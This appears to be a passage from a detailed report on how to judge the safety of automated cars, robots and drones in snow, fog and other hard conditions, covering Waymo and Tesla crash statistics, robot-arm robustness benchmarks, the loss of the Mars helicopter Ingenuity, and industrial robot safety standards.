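Some argue that the crash rate is the fair test of automated cars. People also see badly in fog and skid on snow, so a machine that sometimes misses a pedestrian may still hit fewer of them than a person would. A crash rate reflects the car's other sensors, its speed and its constant attention, which a detector's score on snowy images leaves out. It also includes failures that no engineer thought to test for. In a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association said that the technology "should be judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles". Waymo cites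 a RAND model in which deploying cars only slightly better than people prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

However, crash rates can be measured only after the cars have exposed people to the risk. A crash rate from dry streets is also weak evidence of how safe the cars will be in their first snowy winter.

### How often people crash in snow and fog

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, an average of about 745,000 crashes a year happened in bad weather in the United States from 2019 to 2023. They made up 12% of all crashes, and each year they injured about 268,000 people and killed about 3,800.

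| Weather | Crashes per year | Deaths per year | Deaths per 1,000 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain or mist | 574,000 | 2,810 | 5 |
| Snow, sleet, hail or freezing rain | About 132,000 | 407 | 3 |
| Fog, smoke, dust or blowing snow | 33,000 | 488 | 15 |
| All crashes, in any weather | 6,035,000 | About 40,000 | 7 |

(FHWA's table gives 219,942 crashes for snow and ice, which doesn't fit its own total. Subtracting the other categories leaves about 132,000.)

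Crashes in fog are about five times as deadly as crashes in snow, perhaps because drivers slow down more for snow. Heavy snow cuts average freeway speeds by 5 to 40%, while low visibility cuts them by 10 to 12%. FHWA used to class 22% of crashes as weather-related, but that included crashes on slick roads when nothing was falling.

These counts don't measure the risk per mile in snow because they don't account for how much people drive. Heavy snow reduces freeway traffic by 30 to 44%, and *Weather-Related Crash Risk Forecasting* (2026) notes that people cancel trips and drive more cautiously. *Risk of death in crashes on Ontario's highways* cites an older study of American interstates that found 9.4 crashes per million vehicle-miles during snowstorms and 0.66 in clear weather (5.86 and 0.41 per million vehicle-kilometres), a 14-fold difference. The study covered whole snowstorms on fast roads,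 so the difference may be smaller in light snow on city streets.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo counts 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Axios reported a round figure of 200 million. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
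|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but it had 15. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians instead of 93, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. The reduction was smallest, at 48% (88 instead of 169), for front-to-rear crashes, which include those where another driver runs into the Waymo.

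Waymo builds the human benchmark from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there:

benchmark = Σ s_k h_k

where s_k is the share of Waymo's miles in area k and h_k is the human crash rate there. Suppose people have 2 injury crashes per million miles in the suburbs and 6 downtown. If Waymo drives three-quarters of its miles downtown, the benchmark is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 6, or 5.

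Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for injury crashes that people don't report to the police, which it assumes are 32% of the total. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage would be 74% instead of 82%.

The benchmark does not directly match Waymo and human driving by weather. Waymo says that using the same locations implicitly accounts for many driving conditions, and that neither dataset includes snow because its cities get too little of it. The comparison is less certain for rain, because if Waymo pauses its service in a storm while people keep driving, only the human rate includes the storm.

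Avoiding bad weather can explain only a small part of the gap between Waymo's injury rate and that of human drivers. About 11% of American injury crashes happen in bad weather. Even if Waymo had avoided all such weather, and researchers removed those crashes from the human total but kept the miles, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 80% lower than the human rate.

### An independent check

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison for IIHS, the insurers' research institute. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny scrapes involving automated cars, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its rate of 1.28 per million miles was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: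 60 to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco.

In this study, two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3.1%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of the human crashes. With so few crashes, Waymo's true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 11%. Teoh and colleagues also didn't know how many miles were driven in each type of weather, so they warn that these shares don't show how likely a crash was in wet conditions.

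Empty cars complicate injury counts because they have nobody inside to hurt. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in those 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless cars from all companies with human-driven cars in crashes above a set level of severity. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

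Waymo's cars are also newer than average, but their age explains little of the difference in injury claims. In a study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

### Rain, dusk and turning

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, studied weather and light directly. They matched each of 548 crashes of highly automated cars in California with five crashes of human-driven cars that happened at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and at a similar time and day of the week. They then used a regression to estimate which features made it more likely that the crashed car was automated.

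The odds ratios were 0.34 for rain, 5.25 for dawn or dusk, and 1.99 for turning. Abdel-Aty and Ding interpret these as differences in crash risk. They suggest that radar helps automated cars in rain, and that changing light at dawn and dusk interferes with their sensors.

The design can't establish this, because every car in the data crashed. Leaving aside the matching, the odds ratio for rain combines two things:

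OR = [(a_rain / a_dry) / (h_rain / h_dry)] × [(A_rain / A_dry) / (H_rain / H_dry)]

Here a and h are the crash rates per mile of automated and human-driven cars, and A and H are the miles they drive. Suppose rain doubles both crash rates, so the first bracket is 1. If people drive 9% of their miles in rain and automated cars only 3%, the odds ratio is 0.31. A result like the one for rain could therefore arise just because companies drove their cars less when it rained.

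The result for dawn and dusk has a wide confidence interval, from 2.6 to 10.8, and is also odd, because crashes matched by time of day should mostly happen in similar light. The remaining differences in lighting may come from the season or from how different forms record it. In the full, unmatched data, 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human-driven ones, and 11% happened in rain, compared with 5%. Both differences are in the opposite direction from the matched results, although the full data also include about 1,000 crashes with driver assistance.

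Some of the automated cars were under manual control when they crashed, and the final model has no variable for snow or fog. The study justifies a closer look at low light, but it doesn't show that automated cars are five times as dangerous at dusk. The finding on turning is also uncertain. Jang found that crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, but cautions that the two studies are not directly comparable.

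### How an average can hide the snow

Suppose people have 2 crashes per million miles in clear weather and 6 in snow, and drive 10% of their miles in snow. Their average is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6, or 2.4 crashes per million miles. If a driverless fleet that never drives in snow has 1.8, it looks 25% safer than people, but it is only 10% safer than they are in clear weather.

If the fleet's rate in snow were 12, its average on the same mix of miles would be 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 12, or 2.82, making it about 18% more dangerous than people. We can't tell from the clear-weather rate of 1.8 whether the rate in snow is 12 or 3.

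| Who drives | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| People in all weather | 2.40 |
| Machines in all weather | 2.82 |
| Machines in clear weather, people in snow | 2.22 |

With these numbers, the safest arrangement is to park the automated cars when it snows, even if their passengers then drive themselves. The fleet would match people's overall average if its rate in snow were 7.8. At a rate of 7 in snow, it would be safer than people over the year but more dangerous in snow, and pedestrians in a snowstorm would face the higher risk.

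An average can also make a fleet look more dangerous than human drivers when it is safer. A fleet with rates of 1.8 in clear weather and 5 in snow is safer than people in both, but if it drives 30% of its miles in snow, its average is 2.76, which is worse than people's 2.4. The remedy in each case is to compare rates within the same weather, or to weight the human benchmark by weather, as Waymo weights it by location.

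### Tesla's figures for driver assistance

Driver assistance needs a separate comparison because its crash rate reflects both the software and the driver supervising it. Tesla executives said in 2025 that a car using Full Self-Driving (FSD) was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla later changed its method and now gives the figure as seven times on its website.

On 28 May 2026, Reuters (2026) published an examination of those figures, which 11 traffic-safety researchers had reviewed. It found several mismatches:

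- Tesla compared its own crashes in which an airbag deployed with national crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. A University of Michigan researcher compared airbag crashes on both sides and found that Teslas using driver assistance went about three times as far between crashes, not ten.
- The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle 12.8, so many of the older vehicles lack automatic emergency braking.
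- Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on within the previous five seconds. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds.
- Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and often switch such systems off when traffic gets difficult.

The researcher warned that the corrected factor of three doesn't mean FSD is three times safer, because the other problems remain. Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions.

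Two of these problems matter especially in bad weather. Suppose FSD has no effect on safety and drivers switch it off whenever it snows. With the rates above, Teslas using FSD would have 2 crashes per million miles and the average driver 2.4, so FSD would appear to prevent a sixth of crashes. Because of the time limit, if a driver takes over as a whiteout begins and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla's figures leave the crash out, even though FSD drove the car into the whiteout.

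In a letter on 16 June, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They wrote that Tesla may receive no data from a crash that destroys the car's communications, and criticised NHTSA for not requiring companies to report how far their cars drive. Without that mileage, the nine crashes in NHTSA's investigation of FSD in poor visibility can't show whether FSD is better or worse than an unaided driver in fog.

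### The data that would answer the question

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a valid comparison has to align crashes with mileage and account for place, road type and operating conditions. For weather, researchers would need:

- miles by hour and area, for automated and human-driven cars, so that they can add weather records
- crashes that meet the same threshold of severity on both sides
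- the times and places in which a company paused its service or refused trips
- whether software, a remote operator or a person in the car was driving, and when control last changed.

Teoh and colleagues ask for mileage by month and location, but monthly totals can't isolate a six-hour snowstorm. The senators' request for data on operating conditions comes closer to what is needed. Waymo says the main obstacle is the data on human drivers, whose mileage is often reported as an annual average. Hourly traffic counts could provide some of the missing detail.

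A fleet needs more snowy miles to show that it is safer than people when the outcome being compared is rarer. If people have 6 crashes per million miles in snow, a fleet could show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often by driving half a million snowy miles without a crash, or about 2 million with six crashes. For serious injuries, if the human rate in snow is the same as the all-weather rate of 0.21 per million miles, the fleet would need about 14 million snowy miles without one. Waymo had driven only tens of thousands of miles in snow by October 2025.

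Until such mileage exists, researchers could adapt a method that Jang used. In two-vehicle rear-end crashes, human-driven cars strike another vehicle as often as they are struck, a ratio of 1. Driverless cars struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for every time they were struck. Researchers could calculate this ratio separately for snow, using the number of times each group is struck as a rough measure of how much it drives in snow. A rise from 0.12 to 0.5 would suggest that driverless cars lose much of their advantage in snow.

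The method assumes that a car's chance of being struck depends only on how much it drives. A car that brakes hard for blown snow gets struck more often, which would lower the ratio and make the car look safer. The ratio also covers only crashes between vehicles, so it can't show how often a driverless car hits a pedestrian in snow.

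## Do the findings from cars hold for robots and drones?

Like cars, robots and drones fail more often in conditions their designers did not plan for, but the changes that affect them most can differ. A robot arm that works in dim light may fail when someone moves its camera, and a drone can fail to measure its own speed over smooth ground, even in clear air. Factories, by contrast, protect people from robots mostly without relying on AI perception.

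### Robot arms and moved cameras

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten vision-language-action models that control a simulated robot arm. It started with LIBERO, a standard set of tabletop tasks on which the best of these models succeeded more than 97% of the time. It then changed one of seven things: the scene camera's position and angle, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the layout of the objects. Some changes were small, such as turning the camera by 2 to 10 degrees, while others moved it up to twice as far away. The benchmark has 10,030 tasks. The table shows success rates for five of the models.

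| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | New starting position | Lighting | Noise and blur | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 85.8% | 76.7% | 77.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 68.2% | 51.4% | 72.3% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 73.0% | 75.8% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 59.1% | 25.3% | 34.3% |

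All ten models' success rates fell by more than 44 percentage points when the arm started in a new position. Several did much better under new lighting, partly because they had a second camera on the robot's wrist. When the researchers blacked out the scene camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts using the wrist camera alone. With both cameras blacked out, success fell to nearly zero.

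This supports using several sensors, but only where they don't fail together. Moving the scene camera leaves the wrist camera's view intact, whereas frost or smoke could spoil both. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) hides the wrist camera's images in its tests so that they can't mask a weakness in how a model uses the scene camera.

Fei and colleagues consistently found that combined changes lowered success more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if moving the camera and adding noise affected OpenVLA-OFT independently, the predicted success rate with both would be about 0.597 × 0.767 / 0.971, or 47%. Testing snow and darkness separately may likewise underestimate the danger of snow at night. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another robot benchmark, includes a test that applies all its changes at once.

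As with driving models, training on more varied scenes helped with the kinds of change it included, though by very different amounts. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful runs with the same seven kinds of change and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate on the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With a moved camera it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a new starting position it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

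Newer models have closed part of the gap:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on the altered ones. It reaches 96.2% with new starting positions, which had defeated every model in the 2025 study, but moved cameras and large changes of layout remain a problem.
- *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 96.75% and 80.03% for a model with no extra training on the altered tasks.
- *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a model that loses only 0.5 points to image noise and 1.6 to new lighting, but falls from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moves.

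In the first two cases, the changes made failures six to seven times as common, raising them from 1.8% to 12.2% and from 3.25% to 19.97%. The third shows that a robot can pass a test on bad images and still fail badly after a knock to its camera.

Carmakers fix cameras in known positions, so a moved camera should matter less for a car than for a robot that someone sets up in a kitchen. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) tests such set-up errors, including a twisted camera mount and a wrong calibration between camera and arm. All these success rates measure whether a robot finishes its task. They are weak evidence of how often people would be injured, because a robot that drops a bowl, for example, usually hurts nobody.

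### How a helicopter measures its speed

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity made 72 flights between April 2021 and January 2024, although its designers had planned for no more than five. Mars has no satellite positioning, so the helicopter worked out its own motion. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* and Roumage, Azaiez and colleagues (2025), in *The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed*, describe the method:

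1. Motion sensors measure acceleration and rotation. The software adds up these readings to estimate speed, position and tilt.
2. A camera photographs the ground 30 times a second, and the software picks out features that stand out, such as rocks.
3. From the estimated motion, the software predicts where those features should appear in the next image.
4. It finds where they actually appear.
5. A Kalman filter, a formula that weights each measurement by its expected error, uses the difference to correct the estimates.

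For a camera pointing straight down, the speed is

v = h s / (f Δt)

where h is the height from the altimeter, s is how far a feature moves across the image in pixels, f is the camera's focal length in pixels and Δt is the time between images. Suppose the height is 10 metres, f is 400 and a feature moves 4 pixels in a thirtieth of a second. The helicopter is then moving at 3 metres per second. Tilting by one degree would also shift the feature, by about 7 pixels, so the software has to subtract the effect of rotation first.

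Everything depends on finding the same feature twice. A common way to do this is to take a small patch of the first image and look for the shift s that makes

E(s) = Σ [I₁(x) − I₂(x + s)]²

as small as possible. I₁ and I₂ are the brightness in the two images, and the sum runs over the pixels x in the patch. A patch with a pebble in it fits well in only one place. A patch of smooth sand fits almost equally well everywhere, so camera noise decides the answer. Parallel ripples cause another problem, because a patch can slide along a ripple without changing and can also match the next ripple. Fresh snow under a cloudy sky has the same effect, since it has little texture and casts few shadows.

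### Ingenuity's last flight

By early 2024, Ingenuity had reached an area of steep, nearly featureless sand ripples. According to SpaceNews, its navigation began to have problems on Flight 70, and these triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. The helicopter touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres per second, five times what its designers had allowed for, but showed no apparent damage.

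Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was meant to be a short hop to check the helicopter and photograph the area. According to *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which built Ingenuity for NASA, the helicopter climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began to descend after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. At 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact. It most likely landed hard on a slope while moving sideways and tipped so quickly that all four rotor blades snapped.

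The 12 seconds without good tracking were long enough for a serious error to build up. If the software's estimate of tilt is wrong by one degree, part of Mars's gravity registers as a sideways acceleration of about 0.065 m/s². After 12 seconds, the speed estimate is wrong by about 0.8 m/s, more than the 0.5 m/s the landing gear was designed for. False matches between patches of sand could have made the error larger.

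JPL's investigators had little data and said other scenarios were possible. SpaceNews reports that Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said unobserved damage from the previous flight or fatigue over time might have contributed to the broken blades. The slope mattered too, because the designers had assumed flat ground. Grip told CBS News that the slope was probably the steepest Ingenuity had landed on (*Lessons learned from Ingenuity Mars helicopter will play into designs*).

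Ingenuity navigated with a feature tracker and a Kalman filter that engineers wrote by hand, so the crash is not evidence about neural networks or their training data. It does show that conventional software can also fail when an image contains too little information. In ISO 21448's terms, sand with little texture was the triggering condition, and the system's dependence on texture was the insufficiency.

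The crash also shows that a fallback can itself be unsafe when navigation fails. On Flight 71 the helicopter landed because it had trouble navigating, but a safe landing requires an accurate speed estimate, which it no longer had. A car that cannot perceive its surroundings well can at least brake to a halt without knowing its exact speed.

Most drones on Earth can get their speed from satellite positioning, so the danger is greatest where the signal fails, such as indoors or under bridges. JPL's *NASA Tests Drones in Death Valley, Preps for Martian Sands and Skies* (2025) reports that engineers have flown research drones over desert dunes to improve the software. They found that the camera filter affects how well a drone tracks the ground, which suggests that a better camera could record some of the missing texture.

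### A death at a packing plant

On 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man at a vegetable packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether the machine was working properly. According to CBS News (2023), the robot's arms grabbed him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, and he died of head and chest injuries.

Dawn's *Industrial robot kills one in South Korea* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the robot had "apparently" failed to distinguish the man it killed from the boxes it was handling. In SunStar's *Robot crushes worker to death*, a police official said that the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes, and that security video showed the man approaching with a box in his hands, which probably triggered the robot.

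Police had not established a cause at that point and were investigating a possible defect, poor design and human error. If the official was right, the sensor may have correctly detected a box, and the machine had no effective check for a person holding it. In that case, better box recognition would not have saved him. The reports also don't show that the robot used a learned model, so this death is weak evidence about AI perception.

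### Deaths and injuries involving robots

*Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) identified 41 deaths, fewer than two a year. In South Korea, *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* counted 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which robots injured operators, 355 of them in manufacturing. Maintenance is a particular risk because it brings people close to the machine. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that robots caused 6 of 203 accidental deaths during maintenance in South Korean manufacturing between 2014 and 2018.

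The true numbers may be higher. CDC's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* explains that American injury records have no standard code for robots and lack detail on how each incident happened. Layne had to read written descriptions of deaths, and Suresh, Konda and colleagues, in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, had to search for claims by keyword. These totals therefore don't show how many people were hurt because a robot failed to detect them. The totals come mostly from factories, so they can't be used to predict the risk from robots in homes and streets.

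### Safety without recognising people

Factories have kept deaths fairly rare without relying on robots to recognise people. The current standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), covers fences and other guards, devices that detect a person's presence, minimum distances, monitored speed limits and protective stops.

A light curtain, a typical presence sensor, sends a row of infrared beams across an opening. The robot stops if anything blocks a beam, so the device doesn't have to distinguish a person from a box. Dust or snow in the beams also stops the robot, which delays production but injures no one.

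Engineers certify these devices by how rarely their parts fail dangerously. A common requirement, performance level d, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A detector's average precision cannot replace this rating, because a neural network can miss a person even when all its parts are working.

Some robots work without a fence. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, lists three methods that the 2025 standard now covers. In hand guiding, a person steers the robot directly. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot slows or stops as someone approaches. The distance at which it must begin to stop is roughly

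S = v_h (t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + B + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r the robot's speed, t_r the reaction time, t_s the stopping time, B the robot's braking distance and C an allowance for an outstretched arm and measurement errors. With a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a robot moving at 1 metre per second, times of 0.1 and 0.4 seconds, a braking distance of 0.2 metres and an allowance of 0.3 metres, the robot has to start stopping when the person is 1.4 metres away.

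The third method, power and force limiting, allows the robot to touch people but keeps the contact too weak to cause serious injury. It works in fog or complete darkness. But a force that is harmless to an arm may injure an eye, and even a slow robot can trap a hand. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, an analysis of severe injuries reported to the US workplace safety regulator, calls for guards and for collision avoidance that can detect individual limbs.

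### Robots among the public

These standards do not cover most robots that the public will meet. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety*, the first part of the standard excludes non-industrial uses such as healthcare and consumer products, although designers can borrow its principles. The table shows how far each safeguard could carry over.

| Safeguard | Delivery robot on a pavement | Humanoid in a home | Drone |
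|---|---|---|---|
| Separation from people | Rarely possible | Only in empty rooms | Possible over empty land |
| Stop when anything comes near | Yes, with false stops in snow | Yes, if it can keep its balance | It can hover, but must keep flying |
| Low speed | Yes | Yes, but it can still fall on someone | Yes, but it can still fall on someone |
| Limited force | Yes, if it is light | For its arms, but not for a fall | Only if it is very light |
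| Cutting the power | Safe on level ground | It may fall | It falls |

Impact energy explains much of the difference. A 50-kilogram delivery robot at 1.5 metres per second carries about 56 joules. A 70-kilogram humanoid whose centre of mass drops 0.8 metres releases about 550 joules, and a 2-kilogram drone falling 30 metres releases slightly more, ignoring air resistance. A two-tonne car at 50 km/h carries about 193,000 joules, so cars at ordinary speeds cannot rely on limiting the force of contact.

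Humanoids therefore need a different kind of emergency stop. heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* describes one that keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. An earlier version of Digit relied on an external safety controller, which created a new hazard because, according to Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, the robot would fall if it lost communication with the controller.

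So far, makers have mostly kept humanoids away from people. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, a humanoid maker says a robot working near people must first recognise that someone is a human and "not a stone pillar". The maker says it has solved this problem, but the approach makes safety depend on perception again. A robot that stopped for both people and pillars would avoid that weakness, but it would get less work done in a crowded room.

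*Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Agility's latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes near. Kneeling shortens the robot's fall, but it has to detect the person early enough to get down. Daniele Pucci, chief executive of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, argues in Robotics & Automation News' *Interview with Generative Bionics CEO* (2026) that good average performance doesn't make a machine safe in the worst case. His company is developing touch sensors that cover a robot's whole body. The sensors don't depend on light or a clear lens, but they detect a person only on contact, so the robot must already be moving slowly.

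Standards for these machines are still at an early stage. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that standards lag behind the technology. Agility has proposed an ISO standard for robots that have to balance (Automation World, *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*). In August 2026, China published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety (People's Daily Online, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).
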